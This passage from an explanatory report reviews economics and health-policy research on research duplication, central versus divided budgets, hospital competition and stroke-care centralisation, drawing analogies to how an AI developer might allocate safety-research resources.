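They turn this idea into two propositions. Each team picks a project from a range, with the most conventional projects in the middle, and the closer together the two projects are, the more correlated their results. In Proposition 2, results can vary in quality, unusual projects cost more, and closer projects are more likely to produce results of similar quality. If good and bad results are distributed symmetrically, the teams choose projects that are too similar.

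In Proposition 3, Dasgupta and Maskin simplify the results to success or failure, so they no longer need to assume that the winner receives the full social benefit or that the teams don't mind risk. All projects now cost the same, but unusual ones are less likely to succeed. The teams again choose projects that are too highly correlated. Both propositions compare only symmetric arrangements, in which the teams are equally far from the middle, and Dasgupta and Maskin call their conclusion tentative.

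The proof of Proposition 3 also shows that the gap between the teams' incentives and society's shrinks as a sole success becomes more valuable relative to a shared one. A team that gets little from succeeding alongside its rival has more reason to try something else. Fiercer competition reduces duplication in Letina's model for the same reason.

Both propositions require that choosing a different project carry some disadvantage. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, found that neither society nor competing firms have any preference for correlation in itself. Dasgupta and Maskin agree that without such a disadvantage, rivals and planner alike would choose the most different projects available. In the numerical example, if the unusual method had the same 50% chance of success, switching to it would raise a team's expected reward from 0.275 to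 0.375, and the team would switch without any encouragement.

How much research teams will crowd together therefore depends heavily on how hard it is for them to work on something different. They may have to build new tools, learn an unfamiliar field or persuade reviewers who don't know how to judge the work. If these obstacles are small, Dasgupta and Maskin's model gives little reason to worry about crowding.

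### Competition and risk

Rivals can also resemble each other in how much risk they take. *How competition propels scientific risk-taking* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2025) models researchers competing for a limited number of prizes, which go to the most valuable successful results. Riskier projects produce more valuable results when they work. If everyone chose the same level of risk, any one researcher could do better by choosing a slightly riskier project, since a success would then beat all the others. So they can't all settle on the same level. In a small group, some choose risky projects while others choose safer ones and hope the risky ones fail.

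In a large group, enough of the researchers who take risks succeed that a safe project is unlikely to win a prize, so researchers choose similar levels of risk. With one prize for every four researchers, nearly everyone chooses a project with about a 25% chance of success. A developer that adds teams and prizes in the same proportion may therefore get less variety in risk. The subjects could still vary, because two equally risky projects can have nothing else in common.

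Dasgupta and Maskin regard the extra risk as another distortion and show that, under fairly broad conditions, rivals take more risk than is best for society. Gross and Bergstrom view the extra risk more favourably because other incentives in science encourage caution, which competition may offset.

### Limits on the damage, and how credit can reduce it

In *The Shared Discovery Paradox*, Nakajima (2026) calculates how much crowding can lower the chance of success in a simple search. One of several boxes contains a prize, and N searchers with the same information about its location each open one box. Those who open the right box split the prize equally. The best assignment of searchers to boxes is at most 2 − 1/N times as likely to find the prize as any equilibrium. Earlier work on similar games had already established this limit. For two searchers it is 1.5, which matches the 50% in the bottom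 row of the table.

Suppose ten research teams always succeed, and they can choose among one approach worth 10 points and nine others worth 1 point each. If all ten work on the first approach and split the credit, each earns 1 point and none would gain by leaving. The developer gets 10 points when it could have had 19. Crowding in games of this kind can waste almost half the possible value, but never more. Hopenhayn and Squintani's researchers achieve only 28% of the possible value because they keep paying to move from one crowd to the next.

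Losses can be substantial without reaching the limit. Nakajima gives eight searchers a pool of clues about which of sixteen boxes holds a prize. A coordinator who sends them to the eight most likely boxes finds the prize 86% of the time. Without a coordinator, they find it 60% of the time and open fewer than three different boxes on average. Part of this loss arises because Nakajima has them all randomise in the same way, with no means of agreeing who opens which box.

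As a remedy, Nakajima proposes paying a searcher only for being the sole finder. A searcher's expected reward then equals what that searcher adds to the group's chance of success. In the example of the conventional and unusual methods, a team would expect 0.05 from staying and 0.15 from switching, so it would switch. If there are enough boxes for all the searchers and each box might hold the prize, every equilibrium in which nobody randomises is as good as the planner's assignment. In safety research, however, two teams that independently confirmed the same result would both go unpaid, and each would have a reason to hope that the other failed.

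Another remedy is to offer extra credit for the less crowded work. In the example that opened this section, the developer could offer 8 points for success on B, even though it values that success at 6. A team that left A for B would then expect 4 points instead of 3, so it would do better by moving than by staying, where it expects 3.75.

The developer could also leave the prizes alone and give the senior team all the credit whenever both teams succeed on the same approach. The junior team would then get credit on A only when the senior team fails. It would move to B, because it can expect 3 points there and only 2.5 on A. The developer gets its 8 points because the rule, though it looks unfair, gives the junior team exactly what it would add to A.

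Real science has a similar pattern, the Matthew effect, in which already famous scientists tend to get more than their share of the credit. Bergstrom and colleagues build on earlier work showing that this kind of unfairness can distribute scientists efficiently across problems. That earlier work also found many cases in which no adjustment to the credit system would be enough. Even when suitable rewards exist, they may be hard to find. *Re-incentivizing Discovery* (2016) describes a related game in which researchers have different aptitudes for different tasks. Some set of rewards always leads them to complete as many tasks as possible, but finding it is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every large case. With only a handful of teams, a developer could try the combinations.

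To set the bonus for B, the developer has to know roughly how likely each approach is to succeed. But under the seniority rule, it only needs to know what success on each approach is worth, and the junior team can judge the odds for itself.

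## The case for keeping the money in one central pot

A developer could keep the whole budget and choose the projects itself, instead of adjusting credit to steer teams that choose their own work. In a model in Mosca's paper, a State that does this with its hospitals "tends to create poles of excellence", meaning that a few hospitals get most of the excellent wards. This kind of concentration can be compatible with diversification.

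### A State that plans its own hospitals

The State has a fixed budget and knows what it would cost to make any ward in any hospital excellent. Each patient in the new market goes either to an excellent ward of the right type or outside the State, and either option involves some travel and discomfort. The State chooses wards to minimise the total of its building costs and the patients' travel and discomfort. Excellent wards have room for everyone who needs them.

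Problems of this kind can be hard to solve exactly, so Mosca uses a greedy method, which takes the best single step available at each stage and never reverses it. The State starts with no excellent wards. It builds the one that would reduce the total cost most, then the best one to add to it, and continues until the money runs out or no further ward would reduce the total.

Mosca also assumes that every ward costs the same amount, K, and that travel costs don't depend on the type of ward. The best hospital for the first excellent heart ward is then also the best for the first excellent cancer ward, and the same goes for the second of each. Let P be the number of patients who need a certain type of ward. Let d be the average cost that the next hospital in line would save each of them, given the hospitals that already have that ward. Building it there reduces the total cost by

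P × d − K

Each additional hospital saves patients less than the one before, so d falls along the line. The State therefore never gives a hospital a ward before giving it every ward that more patients need, or before giving that ward to every hospital earlier in the line. (This also requires the cost of leaving the State to be the same for every type of ward, which Mosca doesn't mention.)

Mosca's example has five hospitals and seven types of ward. The first hospital gets excellent wards of five types, the second gets four of those types, the third gets two of those four, and the last two get none. Most of the money goes to two hospitals, but patients can still find five types of excellent ward inside the State.

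The nested pattern doesn't guarantee poles. With money for five wards, the State could put five different types of ward in one hospital or the same type in all five hospitals, and both plans would be nested. Its choice depends on the sizes of the patient groups and the cost of travel.

### The same two hospitals under one manager

Mosca doesn't compare the two systems on the same example, but the comparison is simple. In the State with money for two wards, where the small hospital serves a quarter of the population, the competing hospitals divided the groups of 1,000 and 400 patients between them. A central planner would also make both types of ward excellent, but would put both in the large hospital. All 1,400 patients stay in the State under either system, but 350 travel to the other district under the central plan, compared with 550 when the hospitals compete.

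When the second group had only 4 patients, the competing hospitals both chose the ward for the group of 1,000. The planner would usually do the same, provided the second ward is worth its cost. A second copy of the popular ward saves 250 patients a journey between the districts, while the other ward would keep only 4 patients in the State. The planner would choose the other ward only if leaving the State were about 63 times as burdensome as travelling between the districts.

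In both of Mosca's examples, the two systems offer patients the same services. The planner's aim can change the result. If the State wanted to attract as many new patients as possible, as the hospitals do, it would diversify instead of duplicating in the second example. It would build both wards, because 1,004 patients are more than 1,000.

The nested pattern depends on the greedy method. In one example, three hospitals stand in a row, each an hour from the next, with 40% of the population in the west, 20% in the centre and 40% in the east. One group has 1,000 patients and another has 100. Leaving the State counts as a ten-hour journey, and the State can afford three wards. The greedy method puts the larger group's ward in the centre, then the smaller group's ward there too, and then a second ward for the larger group in the west, so patients travel a total of 480 hours. The best plan puts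 the larger group's wards in the west and the east and the smaller group's in the centre, which reduces the total to 280 hours. Each hospital then has one excellent ward, so there is no pole.

Mosca accepts the greedy answer because exact answers can take too long to compute. But under the other assumptions, a planner with five hospitals has only 32 combinations to consider for each type of ward, so a computer could find the exact answer almost instantly.

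The assumption of equal costs matters too. Mosca concedes that it is improbable but argues that similar costs are close enough, which may not be true. If two hospitals are almost equally convenient and each can improve a different ward slightly more cheaply than the other can, the planner should divide the wards between them accordingly.

The model may be most relevant to research when travel is free. Patients would then gain nothing from a second copy of a ward, so the planner would build each type at most once. Research results are easy to share inside a company, so a central manager has little reason to duplicate work just to make it accessible. The manager's reason to duplicate would be that a first attempt might fail.

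### Moving money to the best projects

The usual argument for a central budget is that one manager can compare all the projects and move money to the best. Stein (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*, calls this winner-picking. A company's headquarters can do this because, unlike a bank, it controls the projects and can take money from one to fund another. Stein finds that this can create value even when headquarters can't raise extra money, and that it may work better when headquarters oversees a small, focused set of projects.

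Suppose two teams have two ideas each, and the budget covers two projects. The value of each idea is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. If each team funds its better idea, the two projects are worth 13.3 on average. A manager who funds the best two of the four gets 14, because one time in three the best two ideas come from the same team.

The manager may also have good reason to spread the money over several approaches. In *Market Structure, Organizational Structure, and R&D Diversity*, Farrell, Gilbert and Katz (2002) consider projects that either succeed or fail, where one success is enough. With a fixed research budget, a company that is the only possible innovator divides its money exactly as society would want, since both want to maximise the chance that at least one project succeeds. If extra spending on a project brings sufficiently diminishing returns, the company spreads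 its money equally over several projects.

### Pooling and uneven demand

With a central budget, an organisation can also direct money to one part that suddenly needs more than the others. New York City's parks department sends inspectors to check reports of dangerous trees and similar problems, and it has traditionally divided its inspectors among the five boroughs. In *Redesigning Service Level Agreements*, Liu and Garg (2024) compared this arrangement with a single team that could go anywhere in the city.

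In their mathematical model, the wait the department can guarantee is inversely proportional to its spare capacity. With five identical boroughs and one type of report, pooling would cut that wait to a fifth, because each borough could draw on all the spare capacity instead of a fifth of it. The gain is smaller when the boroughs differ and almost disappears if one borough accounts for nearly all the risk.

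In 2019, Queens produced 40% of New York's requests and Manhattan 7%. Liu and Garg simulated different policies using that year's 75,076 requests and the number of inspections the department had carried out each day. They scored each policy by its delays and missed inspections, with more weight on urgent reports. Pooling improved the score by about 5.1% over the best policy with separate borough budgets.

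Dividing the budget well made more difference than pooling it. The best separate budgets and priorities improved on the department's actual record by 20%. The same policy would have improved on it by 24% in 2021 and 34% in 2022.

The simulation overstates the benefit of pooling by assuming that inspectors lose no time crossing the city. But it leaves out 2020, when a tropical storm caused a surge of requests. The city already moves staff between boroughs in such emergencies. The 5.1% therefore applies to ordinary years, and a central reserve may help much more in a crisis. A developer could face a similar surge if a model behaved dangerously shortly before release.

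### Lobbying for a larger share

Winner-picking works only if the manager wants to fund the best projects. Stein's argument allows for a selfish manager, because even an executive who wants a big empire should prefer a valuable one to a worthless one of the same size. But a later paper, *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (Scharfstein and Stein, 2000), explains how the heads of a company's divisions can undermine winner-picking.

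In one model, a chief executive divides investment between two divisions. Each division's manager can either do productive work or spend time becoming more attractive to other employers. The manager of a weak division loses less by neglecting it, and so spends more time becoming attractive to other employers. To keep that manager, the chief executive can offer higher pay or a larger budget. The executive prefers the larger budget because it comes mostly at the investors' expense, while pay comes out of money the executive could use for other things. The manager of the strong division already has plenty to run and will accept a cut, so the weak division ends up with too much investment.

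The misallocation can be large. If the executive and the division managers benefit equally from each dollar of output under their control, the executive may keep moving money from the strong division to the weak one until an extra dollar would produce twice as much in the strong one. The misallocation is worst when the divisions are very unequal and the executive has little stake in the company's performance. If both divisions are weak, taking from one manager to satisfy the other doesn't help, so the executive pays both in cash and invests efficiently. In some intermediate cases, each manager lobbies only because the other does, and both would be better off if neither did.

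Several studies that Scharfstein and Stein cite fit this account. Companies with several divisions invested relatively more than independent companies in weak industries, especially when their divisions' prospects differed widely. Investment also followed opportunities more closely when top managers owned more of the company. One economist objected that divisions may differ from independent companies in ways the data don't capture. But another study tracked the same divisions before and after they left their parent companies, and found that their investment followed opportunities more closely afterward.

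Splitting the budget doesn't necessarily stop the lobbying. In the model, the manager of a very weak division lobbies just as much after the company breaks up, but now receives the reward in cash. Teams can also lobby over how large each share of a split budget will be. Scharfstein and Stein add that dividing authority may create more favours to trade. For example, a professor who assigns teaching could give a light load to the professor who recruits staff, in return for hiring a favourite candidate.

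A developer that keeps a central budget can reduce the problem by rewarding the budget's manager for the safety of the models. The manager then also loses out by giving a discontented team leader compute just to placate them.

### What the centre doesn't know

The manager must also be able to tell which projects are good. In the example with four ideas, a manager who judged every idea correctly would score 0.7 points more than the teams. One who chose two ideas at random would score 10 points, 3.3 fewer than the teams. A manager who sometimes judges perfectly and otherwise guesses would have to judge perfectly at least five times in six to match the teams. The example favours the teams, because it assumes that each team always knows which of its own ideas is better.

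*Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) gives reasons to expect managers to fall short. People can extract only part of the relevant information from what they see, and lose some of that when they pass it on. Innovative projects are especially hard to describe because there are few past examples to compare them with. Coordination also takes time, since some decisions have to wait for others.

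Whether the centre needs to decide depends on how the projects are connected. Francetich and Gambardella (2018), in *Managerial Spillovers in Project Selection*, distinguish projects that provide information about each other from projects that share resources. If one project's early results only reveal something about another's prospects, each team can judge its own project, as long as the teams share what they learn.

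Projects that share staff or equipment should be decided on together. Suppose two projects cost 1.2 each and are worth 1 each alone, but 1.3 each if both go ahead. A team judging its project alone would reject it, although the pair would earn 0.2. If sharing raised their value only to 1.15 each, the pair would lose 0.1, but cancelling just one would increase the loss to 0.2. A manager who reviewed them one at a time would therefore keep both.

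Rivalry can produce information. *Incentives, Informational Economies of Scale, and Benchmarking* considers an owner who wants managers to investigate two projects before investing. With two managers, the owner can make each one's pay depend partly on how the other's project turns out, which gives both a reason to investigate properly. One manager for both projects is generally best when the projects' results are weakly correlated, and two are best when the correlation is moderate. When the correlation is strong, one manager may only need to investigate one project and apply the findings to the other.

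### Blind spots and layers of approval

Putting one central manager in charge makes the overall result less predictable, even if that manager judges as well as the average team. Sah compares this to giving all your savings to one investment manager. If ten equally able managers each invest a tenth and make independent mistakes, the average return is the same, but the typical deviation from it is about a third as large. A developer could look for an exceptionally good manager, but Sah points out that nobody can fully foresee which abilities will matter most.

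Sah also describes work with Joseph Stiglitz on two ways of approving projects. In a hierarchy, two managers must both approve a project. In what they call a polyarchy, either manager can approve it alone. If each manager approves 60% of good projects and 40% of bad ones, a hierarchy accepts 36% of the good projects and 16% of the bad ones, while a polyarchy accepts 84% of the good and 64% of the bad.

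The polyarchy is better if rejecting good projects is the more serious problem, which Sah suspects is often true of unfamiliar ideas. Almost all the major office-equipment companies failed to see a market for photocopying; Xerox was the exception. Two journals rejected Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's landmark paper on pricing financial derivatives before one of them reversed its decision. But a polyarchy with a fixed budget may not be able to fund everything it approves, which removes part of its advantage.

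Adding levels of approval leads companies to fund fewer projects only under some conditions. In an example from Farrell and colleagues, 20% of proposals are good, and a good project has a 10% chance of success. Reviewers approve 60% of good proposals and 40% of bad ones, so after two levels of review, 36% of the surviving proposals are good. If reviews are free, the first few levels lead companies to fund more projects, because the surviving proposals are more likely to succeed. If a review costs 0.8 and a project costs 5, each extra level leads companies to fund fewer projects, and with more than two levels they fund none.

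Those companies can spend as much as they like. If a developer instead has a fixed budget of 100, the same figures give these results:

| Levels of approval | Chance of at least one success if reviews are free | Chance if each review costs 0.8 | Projects funded if each review costs 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 20 |
| 1 | 42% | 33% | about 15 |
| 2 | 52% | 29% | about 9 |
| 3 | 61% | 22% | about 5 |

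Reviews become expensive because the developer has to examine more proposals for each one that passes. The table also assumes that reviewers make independent mistakes. If two senior managers overlook the same kinds of flaws, the second review costs as much as the first but catches much less.

A committee can run a central budget instead of a single decider or a chain of them. Sah also analyses committees that fund a project when enough members vote for it. Suppose that funding every proposal would just break even. A simple majority is then the best rule if members are as likely to reject a good project as to accept a bad one. A lower threshold is better if they are more likely to reject good projects than to accept bad ones.

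A committee of three members who judge as accurately as the reviewers above would accept 65% of good projects and 35% of bad ones by majority rule. If one vote were enough, it would accept 94% of good projects and 78% of bad ones. A developer could keep its whole budget in one pot and use both rules, requiring a majority for expensive projects but letting any one member approve a small trial of an unfamiliar idea.

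## What hospitals have done under competition, shared budgets and central planning

In Mosca's model, each hospital can afford only one excellent ward, so a hospital that copies its rival gives up the chance to offer something different. Real hospitals have often been able to do both. For years, American insurers paid hospitals the cost of treatment plus a margin, so a hospital could match its rival's new heart unit without giving up anything else. Economists began to worry that competing hospitals would all buy the same expensive equipment.

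### The medical arms race

Economists call this the medical arms race. Robinson and Luft (1985), in *The Impact of Hospital Market Structure on Patient Volume*, write that sceptics cite it in reply to proposals to control hospital costs through competition.

The argument is that insured patients, who pay little of the bill, have little reason to look for the cheapest hospital, so hospitals compete on what they can offer. They also compete for doctors, who decide where to admit their patients. Kessler and McClellan (1999), in *Is Hospital Competition Socially Wasteful?*, explain why a doctor might prefer a well-equipped hospital. The doctor may not know at admission what treatment a patient will need. Some equipment also lets the doctor bill for more procedures, and some saves the doctor unpaid work. If one hospital buys a scanner, its neighbour may have to buy one too or lose doctors and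 their patients.

An arms race between hospitals is hard to distinguish from ordinary demand, because large cities have both more hospitals and more patients. Suppose a heart unit needs 300 patients a year to cover its costs. A town with 300 heart patients a year can support one unit, and a city with 1,500 can support five, even if the hospitals ignore each other. A researcher comparing the two might wrongly attribute the four extra units to competition.

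In *Is Hospital Competition Wasteful?*, Dranove, Shanley and Simon (1992) modelled which specialised services a local market would have and applied the model to hospitals in California. They found minimal support for the idea of an arms race between hospitals. Many services had substantial economies of scale, so which services a market had depended heavily on its size. They warn that researchers who measure the market badly will overestimate the effect of competition.

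### Rivals that add the same heart services

Horwitz, Hsuan and Nichols (2017), in *The Role of Hospital and Market Characteristics in Invasive Cardiac Service Diffusion*, found much more copying. They followed American hospitals from 1996 to 2014 and recorded when each began offering three heart procedures: angiography, which produces X-ray images of the arteries; angioplasty, which opens a blocked artery; and bypass surgery, which routes blood around the blockage. They counted hospitals within an hour's drive of each other as rivals. They estimated how a hospital's chance of adding a procedure in a given year depended on what its rivals were doing and on how many local people could already get the procedure elsewhere.

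Hospitals were less likely to add a procedure that local people could already get, as Mosca would expect, but more likely to add it if their rivals were adding it that year. The second effect was stronger. In an average year, 2.4% of hospitals without angiography began to offer it. When more rivals were adding it, the chance rose to about 5.4%. For bypass surgery, it rose from 1.0% to 2.8%. (Horwitz and colleagues don't state how large an increase in rivals' adoption these figures assume, but their other results imply about ten percentage points.) They also simulated an extreme case in which many rivals add angiography at once. Although this gives more of the local population access to it, the chance that a remaining hospital follows them rises to 60%.

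Some duplication among new heart units was almost unavoidable, because by 2000 almost 80% of Americans already lived within an hour of a hospital that offered angioplasty. But Horwitz and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which assigning the new services at random to hospitals that lacked them would have given more people access than the hospitals' own choices did.

Rivalry may not explain all the copying. Horwitz and colleagues point out that if a manufacturer promoted its products in one area, or a local conference encouraged hospitals to open heart units, several hospitals might respond at once without reacting to each other. The new units would still overlap, but reducing competition wouldn't prevent it. A developer could similarly misjudge the cause of overlap if it merged two research teams to stop them copying each other when both had been following the same conference.

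### Competition and overlap across 42 services

*Strategic management in local hospital markets* (Trinh, 2020) found a pattern closer to Mosca's prediction. The study used 2015 data on 42 high-technology services, from MRI scans to heart transplants, at 1,726 hospitals in American urban counties with more than one hospital. Trinh paired each hospital with every other hospital in its county and counted the services both offered and those only the first offered. On average, a hospital shared 12.2 services with a rival and had 6.2 that the rival lacked.

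Hospitals in more competitive counties had fewer services in common with their rivals, but the difference was tiny. The coefficient was −0.045, apparently in standard deviations, which would mean that a typical difference in competition between markets went with about 0.3 fewer shared services. Competition had no significant effect on the number of services a hospital offered that its rival did not.

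The results for unequal size look much stronger. The larger a hospital was relative to its rival, the fewer services they shared (a coefficient of −0.666) and the more services it offered that the rival didn't (0.650). Trinh interprets this as large hospitals using their resources to set themselves apart. But the analysis holds the first hospital's own size constant, so a higher size ratio just means a smaller rival, and small hospitals tend to offer fewer services. A hospital with 400 beds would probably share fewer services with a 50-bed hospital than with another of its own size, even if none of them paid attention to the others. The result therefore doesn't show that small hospitals avoid their larger rivals' specialities, as the small hospital does in Mosca's first example.

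Trinh also illustrates a problem that two-hospital models miss. A hospital that adds a service to differ from one rival may be copying another that already offers it. Being different didn't seem profitable, since hospitals with more services that their rivals lacked had higher costs and lower profits, as did hospitals that shared more services.

The findings of Trinh and of Horwitz and colleagues could both be right, because rival hospitals might open heart units in the same year and still differ in transplants or cancer treatment. Horwitz and colleagues tracked when hospitals added three generally profitable procedures, while Trinh counted everything on a much longer list at one point in time. Trinh's single year of data can't show whether competition reduced the overlap or whether competitive counties differed in some other way. Following hospitals over time, as Horwitz and colleagues did,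 makes it easier to see what preceded a decision, but it doesn't rule out a common cause.

### Concentrating stroke care in two English cities

Some of the clearest evidence on central planning comes from stroke care. Until 2010, ambulances in London and Greater Manchester took stroke patients to the nearest emergency department. London had 30 hospitals that treated acute strokes, and planners then chose eight of them to run specialist units with brain scans and stroke doctors available day and night. They intended every stroke patient to go to one of these units first, with an ambulance journey of no more than 30 minutes.

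Greater Manchester's planners originally wanted to treat every stroke patient in a specialist unit too, but worried about longer journeys and about returning patients to their local hospitals. They set up three specialist units, only one of which was open around the clock, and reserved them for patients who arrived within four hours of their first symptoms. Ten district centres treated everyone else. In 2015, Manchester opened the specialist units to all stroke patients and extended their hours.

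*Impact of centralising acute stroke services in English metropolitan areas on mortality* (Morris, Hunter and colleagues, 2014) compared the changes in each city with changes in the rest of England over the same period. *Impact and sustainability of centralising acute stroke services in English metropolitan areas* (Morris, Ramsay and colleagues, 2019) did the same for Manchester's second reform. The last two columns show how much more each outcome changed in the city than in the rest of England.

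| Reform | Patients treated in specialist units | Deaths within 90 days | Average hospital stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, 2010 | 93% | −1.1 percentage points | −1.4 days |
| Manchester, 2010 | 39% | no significant difference | −2.0 days |
| Manchester, 2015 | 86% | −1.3 percentage points (borderline significance) | −1.5 days |

London's lower death rate amounted to about 168 fewer deaths in 21 months, with a margin of error from 19 to 316. The improvement lasted at least until March 2016. *Impact on Clinical and Cost Outcomes of a Centralized Approach* also estimates that London's system saved £811 per patient over the first 90 days.

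Manchester's first reform of stroke care shortened hospital stays without reducing deaths. Deaths seem to have fallen only after most patients could use the specialist units, so the details of the plan mattered as much as the decision to centralise. The hospital records don't include the severity of each stroke, but separate audit data gave no sign that severity had changed.

The averages can hide worse results for patients whom the plan failed to move. Friebel, Hauck and Aylin (2018) found in *Centralisation of acute stroke services in London* that 15% of London's stroke patients were still going to hospital trusts without a specialist unit two years after the reform, about twice the share indicated by the audit data. In the trusts that were supposed to stop treating acute strokes, death rates rose and fewer patients got brain scans. The researchers couldn't tell whether care had worsened,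 the patients had more complex conditions or the records had changed.

London's planners concentrated one service in fewer places, where each unit could treat more patients and keep specialists on duty all night. They didn't ask hospitals to specialise in different things, so the benefit is better evidence about scale than about diversification. It supports Dasgupta and Maskin's point that one large project can be better than several small ones, but it doesn't show that a central manager would choose a better mix of approaches.

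### National plans

Germany has tried to concentrate lung cancer surgery by setting a minimum number of operations. A hospital site generally has to perform at least 75 relevant lung operations each year, after a transitional minimum of 40 in 2024. Riedel, Ried and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of First Time Minimum Volume Regulation on the Surgical Treatment*, compared the year to June 2023 with the year to June 2025. The number of sites fell from 168 to 135, and the share of operations at sites that met the minimum rose from 66% to 90%. Another 24 sites fell short but had permission to continue.

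The rule seems to have encouraged some small sites to grow and others to close. The number of sites performing at least 75 operations rose from 71 to 111, and the total number of operations rose by 11%. Riedel and colleagues had no data on individual patients, so they couldn't determine whether the extra operations were necessary or whether patients did better. They also had no comparison group, and surgeons were already becoming more specialised before the rule. Even so, Germany's hospital reform law extends minimum volumes to whole groups of services, according to *Simulation of the Effects of Minimum Case Volume Thresholds*.

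Pooling can also make outcomes worse. In *One plus one makes less than two?*, Balia, Brau and Pau studied mergers of Italy's local health authorities, which centralised administration and created larger organisations to provide care. They compared death rates in the affected municipalities with those elsewhere and found that mortality rose significantly from the fourth year after a merger, so an evaluation that stopped after two or three years would have missed the increase.

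Concentrating services also increases travel. Ghislandi et al. (2025) report mixed evidence on hospital closures, including a Swedish study in which more heart attack patients died when closures left them further from a hospital.

### What payment rewards

Planners rarely decide everything a hospital offers, and payment rules influence the rest. Kessler and McClellan note that studies using data from before the mid-1980s found that competition raised hospital costs, while most later studies found that it lowered them. In the meantime, more Americans had joined managed care plans, which bargain with hospitals over prices. The Incidental Economist's *The medical arms race* explains that these plans could drop a hospital whose prices rose too quickly, so hospitals could no longer expect insurers to pay for whatever they bought.

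Kessler and McClellan studied how competition affected elderly heart attack patients between 1985 and 1994. They measured competition using predictions of where patients would go, based partly on distance, because a good hospital that attracted patients from far away might otherwise have seemed to face more competition than it did. Before 1991, treatment cost more in competitive areas, though patients there may have been more likely to survive. From 1991, treatment in the least competitive areas cost 8% more than in the most competitive ones, and the death rate was 1.46 percentage points higher. Competition was most beneficial where managed care was common. These results concern costs and deaths, so they don't show directly that hospitals had stopped duplicating services.

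Trinh's data include a direct measure of duplication. Hospitals shared fewer services in states where managed care was more common, although Trinh had predicted the opposite. The coefficient was −0.230, about five times the one for competition, which means that a typical difference in managed care between states was associated with about 1.4 fewer shared services.

Horwitz and colleagues still found copying long after managed care had spread, but government insurers paid for most of the heart procedures they studied, at prices individual hospitals didn't negotiate. Profit seems to have mattered too. For-profit hospitals were 84% more likely than non-profit hospitals to add angiography in a given year, while government hospitals were 40% less likely.

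The reward can be a higher rank instead of money. *Does Hospital Competition Harm Inpatient Quality?* describes how Chinese officials rank hospitals largely by their size and the number and type of their machines. A hospital that wants a higher rank therefore has a reason to buy more equipment, even if a neighbour already has plenty.

Taiwan changed how it paid hospitals without removing their reason to compete for volume. Its national insurer originally paid a fee for each service, and spending grew quickly. In 2002, it put hospital care under one capped budget. Each service now earns a fixed number of points, but the value of a point depends on how many points all the hospitals claim. If the budget is B and hospitals claim X points in total, a hospital that claims x points receives

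B × x/X

Suppose a hospital with 1% of the points increases its services by 10%. Its income rises by 9.9%, compared with 10% under the old system, and the whole increase comes at the expense of the other hospitals. If every hospital does the same, the value of a point falls by about 9% and nobody earns more. The cap protects the insurer but hardly changes what a single hospital gains by doing more.

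*The Impact of Cost-Containment Schemes on Outpatient Services for Schoolchildren* describes doctors under a shared budget as playing a zero-sum game, in which they expand their services to get a larger share. According to *Health Policies, Physician Incentives, and Service Utilization for Non-Acute Diseases in Taiwan*, each point that providers claim for their services is meant to be worth about one Taiwan dollar but is usually worth between 0.80 and 0.95. That means providers claim about 5% to 25% more points than the budget could cover at the target value. Some of that excess may reflect patients' growing needs. *Identifying competitive strategies to improve the performance of hospitals* reports that the budget cap slowed hospital spending but increased competition among hospitals.

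Taiwan's hospitals share one budget, but no manager decides how to divide it, and research teams that share a fixed supply of compute can be in the same position. The payment formula rewards a hospital for doing more of whatever earns points, even if another hospital already meets the need. Competing hospitals may diversify if they are rewarded for serving neglected patients, but they have good reason to duplicate each other's services when matching a rival is more profitable.

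## What research funders and companies have found when they spread or pool money

When a large company's headquarters pays for research, researchers have reason to produce something the whole company can use, whereas when each business unit pays, they have reason to concentrate on that unit's products. Argyres and Silverman (2004), in *R&D, organization structure, and the development of corporate technological knowledge*, compared the patents of companies organised in these two ways. They found that companies with centralised research produced inventions that had a larger and broader influence on later technology.

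### Headquarters money and broader inventions

Central money may have broadened the research, or companies with broad technologies may prefer central laboratories. To help settle this, Argyres, Rios and Silverman (2019), in *Organizational Change and the Dynamics of Innovation*, followed companies as they changed. Every year from 1991 to 2000, a trade association had asked its members how much of their research budget came from headquarters. Argyres and colleagues used the 96 companies that had answered often enough and added others from the same industries, for a total of 670 companies over 20 years. They assumed that the added companies hadn't changed who paid for their research.

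To measure how broad a patent's influence was, they looked at which fields of technology later cited it. If fractions s₁, s₂ and so on of the citing patents come from each field, the patent's breadth is

1 − (s₁² + s₂² + …)

A patent scores 0 for breadth if all its citations come from one field and 0.75 if they come equally from four. The estimates imply that average breadth rises by 17.8% when a company moves from funding all its research through business units to funding all of it through headquarters. Patents also drew on a range of earlier work about 8.5% broader, though this result was not quite statistically significant.

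The changes took about three years to become clear. Meanwhile, more of the companies' inventors became linked through joint patents, which seems to account for 13% to 18% of the change in breadth. Argyres and colleagues doubt that managers simply ordered people to work together, since that wouldn't have taken so long. Companies that decentralised their research budgets showed no clear change, perhaps because working relationships outlast the budget that encouraged them. The evidence on timing comes from only seven companies that centralised sharply. Companies also chose when to reorganise, so something else may have prompted both the reorganisation and the broader research.

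A company's patents can be broad even when its laboratories are all doing similar work. Suppose four laboratories each work in a different field, and only that field cites their patents. Every patent scores 0 for breadth, although the company covers four fields. If all four then switch to the same general-purpose technology, every patent could score 0.75 while the laboratories duplicate each other's work.

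### Research inside conglomerates

In *Firm Boundaries Matter*, Seru (2014) found that the novelty of a company's research dropped sharply after a conglomerate, a company with several unrelated businesses, bought it. Seru compared companies bought in friendly mergers with companies whose mergers had fallen through for reasons unrelated to their research, such as the 1987 stock market crash. Both groups had attracted a buyer, so a difference between them is less likely to reflect the kind of company that buyers choose.

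Seru measured novelty by the average number of later citations per patent. This measure fell by about 60% in companies that conglomerates bought, relative to companies whose mergers were never completed. The drop was larger when the conglomerate already moved money actively among its divisions. There was no such drop after mergers between companies in similar businesses.

Seru's explanation is that researchers know more about a novel project than headquarters does, and may distort what they report if headquarters could take their money away. Executives who expect this become reluctant to fund novel projects. A loss of talented staff doesn't seem to be the main reason, because inventors left both groups at similar rates. The impact of the average inventor's work fell by more than 50% after the merger.

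An acquisition changes a company's owners, managers and strategy as well as its budget, so central budgeting can't have caused the whole 60%. In a January 2020 draft, Koh, Wang and You found a similar decline among acquired companies, but research productivity rose at the buyers and in the merged companies overall. Conglomerates also did better when their businesses used related technologies or a senior executive coordinated their research. A developer that merged two teams and measured only the smaller one's output could therefore mistake an overall gain for a loss.

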